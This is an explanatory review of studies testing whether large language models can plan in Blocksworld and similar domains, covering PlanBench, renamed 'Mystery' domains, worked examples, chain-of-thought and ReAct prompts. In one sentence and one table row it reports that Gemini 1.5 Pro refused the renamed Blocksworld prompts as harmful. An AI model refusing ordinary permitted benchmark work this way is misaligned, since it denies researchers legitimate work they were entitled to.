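| Pick up blue | Hand empty, blue on the table, blue clear | Not allowed, because red is on blue |

The plan fails at the third action, whatever comes after it, because the hand may pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table and clear. The hand is empty and the blue block is on the table, but the block is not clear. The prompt also defines "clear", so the model had all the information it needed to notice the mistake.

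GPT-3 went through the rest of the goal in the order given, with one pick-up and one stack for each pair. Its plan has the same twelve actions as the correct plan, but in a different order. GPT-3 selected the actions the goal required but did not account for how they interfere with one another, which is the part of the work that classical planners do.

Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues (2022), in *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, noticed the same weakness in Codex, OpenAI's model for program code. They examined its failed plans and found that it had trouble building towers from the bottom up. Syntax errors were very rare.

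This may also help to explain why GPT-3 did better on generalisation than on plan generation, even though the printed plans for generalisation are longer. When every block starts on the table, no blocks need to be unstacked, and the actions can be read almost directly from the goal, leaving only their order to find. For a single tower with *n* pairs in the goal, only one of the *n*! possible orders works, which is one in 720 for six pairs but one in six for three. A model that always took the pairs in the order given would therefore solve some of the smaller problems by luck. Some of GPT-3's 33 successes may be of this kind.

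### Weaknesses of the first version

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that they ignored an answer if it had no end tag or if their software could not extract a plan from it. This rule is hard to reconcile with the scores, which are all out of 500. Either the software could read every answer, or the ignored answers stayed in the total and so counted as failures. Which of these happened makes little difference to the main result. Even if the software had read only 100 of the 500 answers in plan generation, three correct plans would give a score of 3%.

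The lack of a human baseline was more serious. Valmeekam and colleagues described the tasks as easy for ordinary people, but they had only anecdotal evidence. A writer at The Next Web thought a person would need to think carefully, take notes and perhaps draw pictures. Without data, readers couldn't tell whether GPT-3 was failing at something trivial or at something many people also fail.

In a revised version of the paper, Valmeekam and colleagues reported a test of 50 people, who each received the domain description, an example and one random problem. Of these, 39 (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of the 39 plans were optimal, though the task didn't require it. Unlike GPT-3, the participants had a practice round, chose their final actions from a list, and earned a bonus for a valid plan. These advantages can hardly explain the gap between their 78% and GPT-3's 0.6%. But 11 of the 50 failed,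 so the problems were not quite as easy for people as the first version had suggested.

The first version of the paper tested only one language model, although its title refers to language models in general. In the weeks after publication, Kambhampati told The Next Web that a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions reached about 5% on plan generation. The revised paper reports 25 correct plans out of 500 for that model, and one out of 200 for BLOOM, a large open model. The low scores therefore extended to other models of the time, although instruction training seems to have helped somewhat.

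Of the test's weaknesses, its use of a single domain could most easily have changed the conclusion. Silver and colleagues ran Codex on 18 domains, with ten problems in each. Their prompts contained two solved problems in PDDL and no description of the actions. Codex solved none of the ten Blocksworld problems, in line with the Arizona State result. It also solved none in 12 other domains, even though the software skipped any impossible action in its plans.

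In a few domains, however, Codex did very well. It solved all ten problems in Gripper, where a robot carries balls from one room to another. The largest had 26 balls and needed 77 actions, but every Gripper plan repeats the same five actions: pick, pick, move, drop, drop. Codex could continue the pattern from the examples for as long as necessary. It also solved eight of ten problems in a domain about getting people dressed, which Silver and colleagues had invented after Codex's training to rule out memorized solutions. Blocksworld, where Codex failed with a handful of blocks, was fairly typical of the 18 domains, but testing only Gripper could have led to the opposite conclusion.

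Silver and colleagues also tried adding the rules to their prompts, in PDDL or in English, and saw no clear improvement in a preliminary experiment for which they gave no figures. Still, the result raises doubt about how much the domain description helped the models of 2022. The printed examples of GPT-3's mistakes raise the same doubt, since each breaks a restriction that the prompt states in plain English.

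Contamination is unlikely to explain scores this low, because familiarity with a domain should raise them. Codex had probably seen Blocksworld in training, because it wrote out the rest of the PDDL domain file when Silver and colleagues gave it the beginning, but it still could not solve the problems.

The same familiarity would make a high score hard to interpret. Valmeekam and colleagues had argued that stated rules let an experimenter introduce unexpected limits, but the June 2022 prompts used only the usual Blocksworld rules. A model that solved all 500 problems might have been following the prompt or relying on what it had learned in training about stacking blocks. This mattered little when only three of the 500 plans were correct, but it became a concern in 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 30% on Blocksworld, as Kambhampati reported in Communications of the ACM.

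## 2023: GPT-4, PlanBench and domains with changed names

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Arizona State group tested it over the next few months. It solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, while base GPT-3 had solved about one in a hundred. The group changed the words in the prompt but kept the same rules, to find out whether GPT-4 was using those rules or what it already knew about blocks.

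### From one domain to PlanBench

By the time Valmeekam and colleagues presented their test at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, they had expanded it into PlanBench, a collection of about 26,250 prompts. The prompts cover Blocksworld and Logistics, a second domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. They also cover copies of both domains with changed names.

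PlanBench made the task of predicting results harder by requiring the complete state after a series of actions, instead of the yes-or-no answer required in 2022.

Plan verification was a new task in which the model checks a plan, as the validator does. The prompt shows three plans with their verdicts: one works, one runs but misses the goal, and one contains an impossible action. The model then judges a fourth plan. If it rejects the plan, it must also give the reason, which is either the first impossible action and an unmet precondition or a goal fact that the plan fails to achieve.

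Valmeekam and colleagues ran all the Blocksworld tasks on GPT-4 and on InstructGPT-3, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions:

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Optimal planning | 33% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | 58.6% | 12% |
| Predicting results | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replanning | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Generalisation | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | 65.3% | 17% |
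| Restated goal, facts in a different order | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Restated goal, full to partial | 87% | 77.8% |
| Restated goal, partial to full | 58% | 60.5% |

GPT-4 did far better than the older model on every task except copying the example's plan. When the new problem differed from the example only in the order of the goal facts, so that the same plan would solve it, GPT-4 got 139 of 600 problems wrong, slightly more than the older model did.

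GPT-4 found valid plans slightly more often than it correctly predicted the results of given actions. This is odd, because a model that planned by working out what each action does should find prediction easier. The scoring may explain the difference, since one wrong fact spoils a prediction, while a plan can be valid even if the model would have described the intermediate states incorrectly. The verification score of 58.6% is not the share of faults that GPT-4 could find, because it also counts valid plans, and a model that approved every plan would get all of those right.

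### The human baseline

Valmeekam and colleagues recruited 50 people on Prolific, an online platform for studies, gave each person one Blocksworld problem, and suggested that they use pen and paper. Of the 50, 39 (78%) solved their problem, more than twice GPT-4's rate of 34.3%. All 11 who failed had included an impossible action. With only 50 attempts, people's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but even 65% is well above GPT-4's rate.

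In a second study, a similar share of people working without help found a valid plan (39 of 49, or 80%). Another 48 people saw a plan from GPT-4 as a suggestion, and 33 of them (69%) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant, so the suggestions may have had no effect.

### What the failed plans lacked

To see how badly GPT-4's plans had failed, Valmeekam and colleagues scored them again, ignoring some of the rules. First they ignored delete effects, so a fact that became true stayed true and no action could undo what another had done. Then they ignored only preconditions, so the hand could take a block from the middle of a stack, and finally they ignored both.

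In the third version, the order of the actions no longer matters. A plan passes if, for every goal fact that isn't already true, it contains an action that makes it true. A plan for putting orange on red therefore fails only if it never stacks orange on red.

About 39% of GPT-4's plans failed even this test. With the full rules and one example in English, about 66% had failed. So roughly 27% of the plans contained the actions the goal called for but had them in an unworkable order or left out steps needed to make them possible. GPT-3's plan for the seven-block tower had the same kind of fault. The other 39% had a more basic one: they lacked an action that can be read directly from the goal.

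### English, PDDL and fine-tuning

GPT-4's score in Blocksworld depended heavily on the notation. With one solved example, it solved 206 of 600 problems (34.3%) in English but only 75 (12.5%) when the rules, the problem and the example were in PDDL, even though the PDDL prompt states more of the actions' effects. GPT-4 may have done better in English because it was trained on far more English than PDDL. In Logistics, however, it solved 28 of 200 problems (14%) with either notation.

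Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, also helped. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned base GPT-3 on 800 solved Blocksworld problems and used another 200 to monitor the training. The model then solved 122 of the 600 test problems, about 20%, up from 6 before fine-tuning, and beat every other model in the study except GPT-4. The researchers called the effect limited, which is fair if the aim is a reliable planner. The model had clearly learned something about Blocksworld, but the score doesn't show whether this was a method for ordering actions or a set of habits tied to particular words.

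### Why change the names

A domain description still consists of familiar words. A language model trained on text about stacking could guess most of the restrictions on "stack the orange block on the blue block" without being given them. A planning program, by contrast, treats `stack` only as a label and would find the same plans if the label were `overcome`.

Drew McDermott had used this fact in the first planning competition in 1998. According to *AIPS Competitions*, a web page about the early contests, two of the six domains were "mystery" domains, logistics problems disguised with "semantically useless names". A planner with built-in knowledge of logistics would have lost its advantage on them. Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld instead, to compare scores on the same problems.

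They made two versions of Mystery Blocksworld. In the first, Valmeekam and colleagues chose real words that have nothing to do with what the actions do, with the intention of deceiving the model. In the second, they used random strings of letters and digits. Here is the rule for picking up a block in all three forms:

| | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up | attack | 1jpkithdyjmlikck |
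| Must be true before | block is clear | province object | aqcjuuehivl8auwt object |
| | block is on the table | planet object | 51nbwlachmfartjn object |
| | hand is empty | harmony | 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| Becomes true | hand holds the block | pain object | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj object |

The three facts in the middle rows become false afterwards. The renamed prompts have to list these changes explicitly, because nobody could guess that attacking an object ends harmony.

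### The scores after renaming

These are the numbers of problems that each model solved, out of 600, with one worked example in English:

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) | 12 (2%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues printed GPT-4's answers to one problem in all three versions. It is the familiar one in which red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is orange on red. With the names translated back, the answers are:

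| Step | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Unstack red from blue | Unstack red from blue |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Put down red | Put down red |
| 3 | Unstack red from blue | Pick up yellow | Pick up yellow |
| 4 | Put down red | Stack yellow on red | Stack yellow on orange |
| 5 | Pick up orange | Unstack orange from red | |
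| 6 | Stack orange on red | | |

Only the first plan is valid. The other two fail at the third step, because yellow is on orange and the hand can pick up a block only from the table. Neither plan stacks orange on red, so both would fail even with all the relaxations. Yet this problem was easy to solve by imitation, because the shortest correct plan has the same order of actions as the worked example. With random strings, GPT-4 copied that order exactly but chose the wrong objects.

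Replacing ordinary names with misleading words also made GPT-4's plans much harder to repair, which is a more gradual measure than the share of valid plans. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps with ordinary names and 16.1 with misleading words, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. With misleading words, GPT-4's drafts were therefore slightly worse than no draft, but still better than random plans, which took LPG about 20 steps.

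Feedback also made little difference when the words were misleading. In another experiment, GPT-4 received feedback from VAL on what was wrong with its plan and could try again for up to 15 rounds. It eventually solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems that it had failed at first, but only 5 of 50 with misleading words. This comparison may be unfair, because the renamed prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues printed for the experiment contains a mistake. Its rule for stacking lists "pain object", which means that the hand holds the block, among both the facts that become true and the facts that become false. The prompt they printed for the main test has the correct rule.

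### Was GPT-4 recalling?

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 probably succeeded with ordinary names by pattern matching, since real reasoning should still work when the names change. The drop in performance after renaming shows that GPT-4 was not working from the stated rules alone. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was recalling Blocksworld solutions, because renaming changes several things at once.

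The renamed English prompt also changes the form of the sentences, listing facts in a rigid format where the ordinary prompt describes a person's restrictions in everyday language. In PDDL, where only the names change, GPT-4's score fell from 12.5% to 2.8%, a proportionally smaller drop than the one in English, from 34.3% to 4.3%. The new sentence format may therefore explain part of the English result, but changing the names has a large effect on its own.

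Misleading words may also be hard to read, since a model has to ignore the usual meanings of words like "attack" and "pain" to follow the rules. This difficulty is unrelated to planning. The words can also prevent a test altogether. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* has no Mystery Blocksworld score for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because the model refused to answer, on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

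GPT-4 did worse with random strings, which have no meaning, than with misleading names. This suggests that misleading meanings were not the main obstacle. But random strings are a poor control, since a model has to copy 16 characters exactly every time it mentions a fact or an action. Short, neutral symbols would be a fairer test, and *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) later used names like "act3" for stacking.

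There was already some evidence of this kind in 2023. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write a Python program that could solve any problem in a given domain. They ran each program on a few training problems and gave GPT-4 up to four chances to fix its errors. Then they repeated the experiment with nondescriptive identifiers in place of all the names. In the five domains where GPT-4 had done well, the average share of new problems that its programs solved fell sharply:

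| Domain | Ordinary names | Nondescriptive identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90% | 10% |
| Forest | 100% | 11% |
| Gripper | 90% | 10% |
| Ferry | 80% | 0% |
| Heavy | 60% | 0% |

These figures don't carry over directly to PlanBench, because writing a program is a different task from writing a plan. But GPT-4 failed here without the ordinary names, even though the replacement names were not misleading.

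The last row also counts against the recall explanation. Silver and colleagues invented Heavy for this study, so GPT-4 can't have seen the domain or its solutions in training. The task is to stack items in a box, and an item may only rest on a heavier one, so a program has to start with the heaviest item. A reader can infer from the word "heavier" that the items form a single order from heaviest to lightest, which is most of the solution. Without the word, GPT-4 would have had to discover this order from a list of pairs. GPT-4 succeeded with ordinary names by understanding a word and applying it to a new problem, rather than by recalling a stored plan or reasoning from the rules alone.

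Changed names would probably make planning harder for people too. Silver and colleagues remark that names matter a great deal to humans trying to make sense of a PDDL domain. The participants in the Arizona State studies saw only ordinary blocks, so their 78% can't be compared with GPT-4's 4.3%. Someone with pen and paper might soon notice that "craves" behaves like "is on top of", but without data on how many people would, the size of GPT-4's drop is hard to judge.

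Fine-tuned models can show a cruder kind of recall. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model fine-tuned on planning problems, but not on the renamed domain, produced no executable plans for renamed Blocksworld. It tended to ignore the new rules and answer with the original Blocksworld actions, which were not in the prompt. GPT-4 didn't do this. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the models in all their experiments used only the actions in the domain description.

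### Giving GPT-4 the translation

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that in 2024 the Arizona State group added a dictionary to the prompt with misleading words. It told the model to think of the objects as alphabet blocks on a table and gave the ordinary meaning of every fact and action. "Harmony", for example, was a codeword for an empty hand. The model could plan in ordinary terms but had to give its answer in the renamed ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems, which suggests that unfamiliar names were not the only obstacle.

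The group had expected much more, because language models translate well and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the same problems in ordinary English. They took the result as a sign that GPT-4 could not combine these two abilities. The dictionary did help, perhaps by more than the rise from 4.3% suggests, because the prompt they printed has no solved example, and without one GPT-4 had solved only 1 of 600 renamed problems.

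Translation errors could account for the remaining gap, but only if they were fairly common. A small problem has about 14 facts and actions to translate. If GPT-4 got each one right 92% of the time, it would get all 14 right in about 31% of cases. Combined with its usual success rate of about 35%, this would give a score of roughly 11%. But an error rate of 8% seems high for looking up words in a short list. More likely, GPT-4 often tried to write the renamed plan directly instead of translating as a separate step.

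A high score on a renamed domain also would not settle whether a model can plan, because the problem keeps the same structure and the model may recognize it. Corrêa and colleagues later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly lower when they changed the names, and that it regularly identified Blocksworld under the new ones.

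## 2023 and 2024: what the worked examples contribute

Unlike common-sense benchmarks, the Arizona State prompts of 2022 stated the rules of the domain and included a solved example. Comparing the two kinds of test therefore can't show how much either feature matters on its own. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the rules and the examples separately, which gives four kinds of prompt.

Two groups have covered three of the four. The Arizona State group always stated the rules and ran the same problems with and without an example. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave models anywhere from one to several hundred solved problems but no description of the actions. Both groups tested GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld:

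| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, no example | 40% | 24% |
| Rules, one example | 23% | 17% |
| No rules, one example | close to 0% | 35% |
| No rules, many examples | 43% (200 examples) | 48% (40 examples) |
| No rules, no example | no score | no score |

With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo did much better when the prompt also stated the rules, while Gemini did much better without them. The comparison is rough because the groups worded their prompts differently and the DeepMind problems had up to seven blocks instead of five. Larger problems might explain part of GPT-4 Turbo's low score without rules, but they can't explain Gemini's higher one.

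Neither group reported a score for prompts with no rules and no example. A model might reproduce the usual four actions from its training, but the prompt wouldn't specify how to write them. The household tests of 2022 came closest to this setup, though even the VirtualHome prompts contained an example.

### One example, with the rules held fixed

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules and either one solved example or none. These are the numbers of problems it solved:

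| Domain and notation | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, English | 210 of 600 (35%) | 206 of 600 (34.3%) |
| Blocksworld, PDDL | 106 of 600 (17.7%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |
| Logistics, English | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Logistics, PDDL | 11 of 200 (5.5%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld (misleading words), English | 1 of 600 (0.2%) | 26 of 600 (4.3%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld (misleading words), PDDL | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 17 of 600 (2.8%) |

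(The paper gives the first score as 34.6%, but 210 out of 600 is 35%.)

On ordinary Blocksworld, the example made no difference in English and seems to have hurt performance in PDDL. It helped in Logistics and with the changed names, where GPT-4 did badly without it. The printed Logistics answers suggest why. The problem requires moving a package from one city to another, and both airplanes start in the wrong city. Without an example, GPT-4's English plan drove a truck between the cities, which the rules forbid, and its PDDL plan loaded the package into an airplane that wasn't there. The one-shot prompt contains the solution to this same problem, which begins by flying an airplane to the package.

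The prompts without an example had to show the format another way. In Logistics, the English version adds a sample to each action, such as loading package_1 into truck_1. The prompts with and without an example therefore differ in slightly more than whether they include a solved problem.

By 2024, the Arizona State group had results for ten models, which it published in *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?*. Each number is out of 600, except for Gemini 1 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld, which had 500 problems:

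| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 | refused | refused |
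| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 | 0 | 2 |

On ordinary Blocksworld, eight of the ten models did worse with an example. The difference was only four problems for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, but it was too large to be chance for the other six. LLaMA 3.1 405B fell from about 63% to 47%. Only Gemini 1 Pro clearly improved. It solved almost nothing without an example, so it may mainly have needed to see the format. When the names were changed, an example helped eight of the nine models that answered, by at most 25 problems.

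The ending of the prompt may explain some of the decline. The one-shot prompts stop after "My plan is as follows", which suited base GPT-3, while the zero-shot prompts end with a direct question. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when they replaced that phrase with a request for a plan in plain text, and they warned that one-shot prompts need careful wording. The other likely cause is that models imitate the example even when it doesn't fit.

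### A copied pattern

GPT-4's failed PDDL plan shows how this can happen. In the worked example, block b is on block c, and the goal is to put c on b. In the new problem, a is on b, d is on c, and the goal is to put c on a. GPT-4 tried to pick up c while d was still on top of it.

| Step | Plan in the example | GPT-4's plan | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack b from c | Unstack a from b | Unstack d from c |
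| 2 | Put down b | Put down a | Put down d |
| 3 | Pick up c | Pick up c | Pick up c |
| 4 | Stack c on b | Stack c on a | Stack c on a |

GPT-4 put the verbs in the right order but moved the wrong block. Its plan, the correct plan and the example all have the same four verbs.

In the example, block b covers c and is also the block that c will end up on. Someone who looked only at the example could therefore conclude either that a plan starts by removing whatever covers the block to be moved, or that it starts by taking down the block that will go underneath. Only the first rule fits the preconditions in the prompt. In the new problem, d is in the way and a will go underneath, and GPT-4 took down a, which matches the second rule.

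When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same PDDL problem with misleading words, it produced the same faulty plan in the new vocabulary, but it solved the problem when given it in ordinary English.

GPT-4 made a similar mistake in Logistics. In the example, an airplane flies to the package's city, picks it up, flies back and unloads it. In the new problem, the airplanes are already beside the package, so three actions are enough: load, fly, unload. GPT-4's PDDL plan was again fly, load, fly, unload. The airplane left without the package, so the package could not be loaded in the second action. GPT-4 solved this problem correctly in English.

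These are single cases, printed to illustrate the prompts, and they don't show how often GPT-4 copied. Valmeekam and colleagues also retested InstructGPT-3 on the Blocksworld problems it had solved, with a different example in the prompt. Accuracy dropped, which they took as a sign of pattern matching. They gave no figure, and a drop was almost certain because the model had already solved every problem in the set, so its score couldn't rise. Swapping the examples on all 600 problems, and counting how many the model newly solved and how many it newly failed, would have been more informative.

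### Examples that include reasoning

A chain-of-thought example can show why actions work, as well as which ones do. Valmeekam and colleagues used one that records the state before and after every action. With it, GPT-4 solved 214 ordinary Blocksworld problems, only slightly more than the 206 it solved with a plain example. When the problems used misleading words, it solved 54 instead of 26, a larger gain but still only 9% of the problems.

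In one printed example of a failure with misleading words, GPT-4 wrote the record in the right format but filled it with false statements. It began by picking up d, which was on c, and justified this by writing that d was on the table, which the initial state didn't include. At the end it declared the plan valid.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether more specific reasoning would help. They wrote examples at several levels of generality:

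- The state-tracking record, which would work for any PDDL domain.
- A general method for Blocksworld, which puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up.
- A stacking method for problems where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower.
- A still narrower version in which the tower is always in alphabetical order, so the model only has to add the next letter.

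The researchers tried each prompt on the problems it was meant for, then compared most of the prompts on 261 tower problems. The towers had 3 to 20 blocks, while the stacking examples showed only two or three.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| No example, "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Plain examples, any Blocksworld problem | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
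| Plain examples, towers | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| State-tracking record | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General Blocksworld method | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking method | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought examples help only when they closely match the problem, and that models match patterns instead of learning a procedure. They wrote that only the most specific prompt came close to GPT-4's 59.3%. Their table doesn't support this, because the general method got GPT-4 to 51.3% and did better than the stacking method with Claude 3 Opus. The general method's examples include taking towers apart, which these problems never require, so the models had to leave out that part of the procedure.

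Their stronger evidence is that accuracy fell steeply as the towers got taller, whichever prompt they used. A model that had learned to add the next block should be able to keep adding blocks. But if the heights were about equally common, towers of up to 12 blocks would make up only 56% of the problems, so GPT-4 must have built some towers at least four times as tall as any in its examples.

Accuracy could also fall as towers get taller even if the model has the method, because a longer plan has more steps to get wrong. A 20-block tower takes 38 actions, so a model that got each one right 98% of the time would complete only 46% of such towers.

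Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with arithmetic. They gave several models all 118 operations on two single digits that result in another single digit, and every model got all of them right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up of these operations, so the researchers ruled out accumulated error. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because in a long expression a model also has to find the right operation and copy the rest correctly, and it can make mistakes in either.

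Results were different on Coin Flip, the puzzle about whether a coin still shows heads. GPT-4 Turbo got 56% right when asked directly, where guessing would get 50%. With worked examples in the prompt it got 99%, and accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps. But the examples were almost unnecessary, since it also got 96% with only the instruction to think step by step, and 97% with examples whose reasoning was incorrect. On the towers, the same instruction barely helped, but a worked method made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo could apparently already keep track of a coin and only needed a prompt to do so, while the tower examples supplied something the models weren't otherwise using.

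### Many examples and no rules

Bohnet and colleagues' prompts open with a problem in PDDL or English and its plan, without first stating the rules. More solved problems follow, and the models have to infer from these examples what each action requires. This is harder because every plan in the prompt is valid. The examples can show that no plan picks up a covered block, but not that doing so is forbidden.

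More examples helped up to a point, which varied between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, then stopped improving or got worse. GPT-4 Turbo peaked at 43% with 200 examples. In Mini-Grid, where a robot moves through rooms and needs keys of the right shape, Gemini reached 77% with 400 examples.

Bohnet and colleagues also gave Gemini the Arizona State group's problems. With that group's English prompts, which state the rules and include one example, Gemini solved 30% of the three-block problems, 18% of the four-block problems and 14% of the five-block problems. With one example in PDDL, it solved 60%, 36% and 24%. The PDDL prompts presumably followed DeepMind's usual format and left out the rules. Gemini evidently didn't depend on the rules, but the results don't show that the rules did harm, because the notation and wording changed too.

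Gemini could have known the rules already. The printed PDDL prompt names the domain, Blocksworld, and uses the standard action names, so a model that had read about Blocksworld could recall the preconditions. Bohnet and colleagues mention renamed actions and objects as another kind of generalization to test, but don't include them in the study. Without that test, it isn't clear whether 40 examples taught Gemini the rules or helped it apply rules it remembered.

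Bohnet and colleagues presented their results as more encouraging than those of Stechly and colleagues. Given 70 examples with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 46% of new problems of that size and 36% of problems with eight or nine blocks. When the 70 examples had eight or nine blocks instead, it solved only 18% of the larger problems. If Gemini had only been copying plans of the right length, the larger examples should have helped more. But going from seven blocks to nine is a much smaller jump than going from three to 20, so the two studies don't really conflict.

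Examples were far more effective as training data than in the prompt. Gemini 1.0 S, a smaller model, solved 12% of the three-to-seven-block problems with 70 examples in the prompt and 96% after fine-tuning on solved problems.

### How similar the examples are

Many published prompts contain examples that closely resemble the question. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) examines a popular prompting method, ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. The paper uses AlfWorld, a text game built on a PDDL domain, where the player does six types of household task, such as heating an object or putting it somewhere. The standard ReAct prompt has two examples of the same type as the task.

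| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same type as the task | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| One the same type, one different | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Both a different type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Both the same type, uninformative thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |

Replacing the thoughts with text unrelated to the task substantially hurt only Claude's performance. Replacing both examples with ones from a different type of task severely hurt every model's performance. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving solutions from the prompt instead of reasoning.

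This is partly unfair to the models. The basic prompt has no domain description, so a model also has to learn from the examples which commands exist. For heating tasks, both replacement examples were about putting an object somewhere, so they didn't show how to heat anything, and a person given the same prompt might fail too.

Two smaller tests avoid this problem because their examples contained every kind of action the task required. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do the same with two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples were about heating an object, which includes picking it up and placing it, and the task was only to put an object somewhere, the rate fell from 18% to zero. The model failed to repeat a procedure or to use only part of it, much as GPT-3 had failed in 2022 when the right plan was shorter than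 the example.

If similarity matters so much, choosing better examples should raise scores. The difficulty is to define similarity. In a pile of 100 blocks, a request to put the top block on the table and a request to put the bottom one there differ by a single word, but one takes a couple of actions and the other means taking the pile apart. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, therefore compared plans instead of descriptions. They ignored the objects, found the longest unbroken run of actions that two plans *A* and *B* share, and calculated

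similarity = (length of shared run)² / (length of *A* × length of *B*).

Of the two Logistics plans above, the example plan is fly, load, fly, unload, and the correct plan for the new problem is load, fly, unload. They share a run of three actions, so their similarity is 9 / (4 × 3) = 0.75. Two plans with the same verbs in the same order have a similarity of 1.

Zhao and colleagues first had the model attempt each problem with random examples, because the right plan isn't known in advance. They then asked again, using as examples the solved problems whose plans most resembled that attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 43% to 58%, with smaller gains in three other domains. Choosing examples whose descriptions resembled the new problem's did worse than choosing at random in Blocksworld and Mini-Grid.

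The method also worked on larger problems. A refined version, which also removed near-duplicates, used examples with three to seven blocks. It raised accuracy by about 23 percentage points on problems with 8 to 20 blocks, compared with 16 points on problems the same size as the examples. Many of the larger problems need longer plans than any in the examples, so Gemini can't have copied those plans whole. It may have combined familiar sequences of actions, which is more than retrieval but might not involve working from preconditions.

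A similar plan doesn't guarantee success, either. In GPT-4's failure with block d, the example and the correct plan have a similarity of 1. The measure ignores objects, and GPT-4 chose the wrong object.

### In-context learning and emergence

In-context learning is learning from material in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that the supposedly emergent abilities researchers had found with few-shot prompts came from in-context learning. On this view, a good score with examples in the prompt doesn't show that the model acquired the tested ability in training, because the examples supplied part of it.

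The explanation fits GPT-4's results on Mystery Blocksworld, where one example raised the number of solved problems from 1 to 26, and GPT-3.5's results on ordinary Blocksworld, where one example raised the number from 8 to 37. But it can't explain how LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 376 Blocksworld problems with no examples, or why the model solved fewer with one.

A defender of the in-context learning explanation could answer that the stated rules are also part of the context. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that in-context learning can extend to zero-shot prompts. But then it includes reading a set of rules and working out a plan from them, which is what the planning tests were meant to measure, so attributing a success to in-context learning in this broad sense is no longer an objection to it.

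Learning a rule from examples is a real ability, even in the narrow sense. Berti and colleagues describe in-context learning as generalizing from a few examples to tasks and concepts the model wasn't directly trained on, and they treat it as dependent on scale. If larger models can do it and smaller ones can't, it meets Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. People also learn card games by watching a few hands, and we still say they can play.

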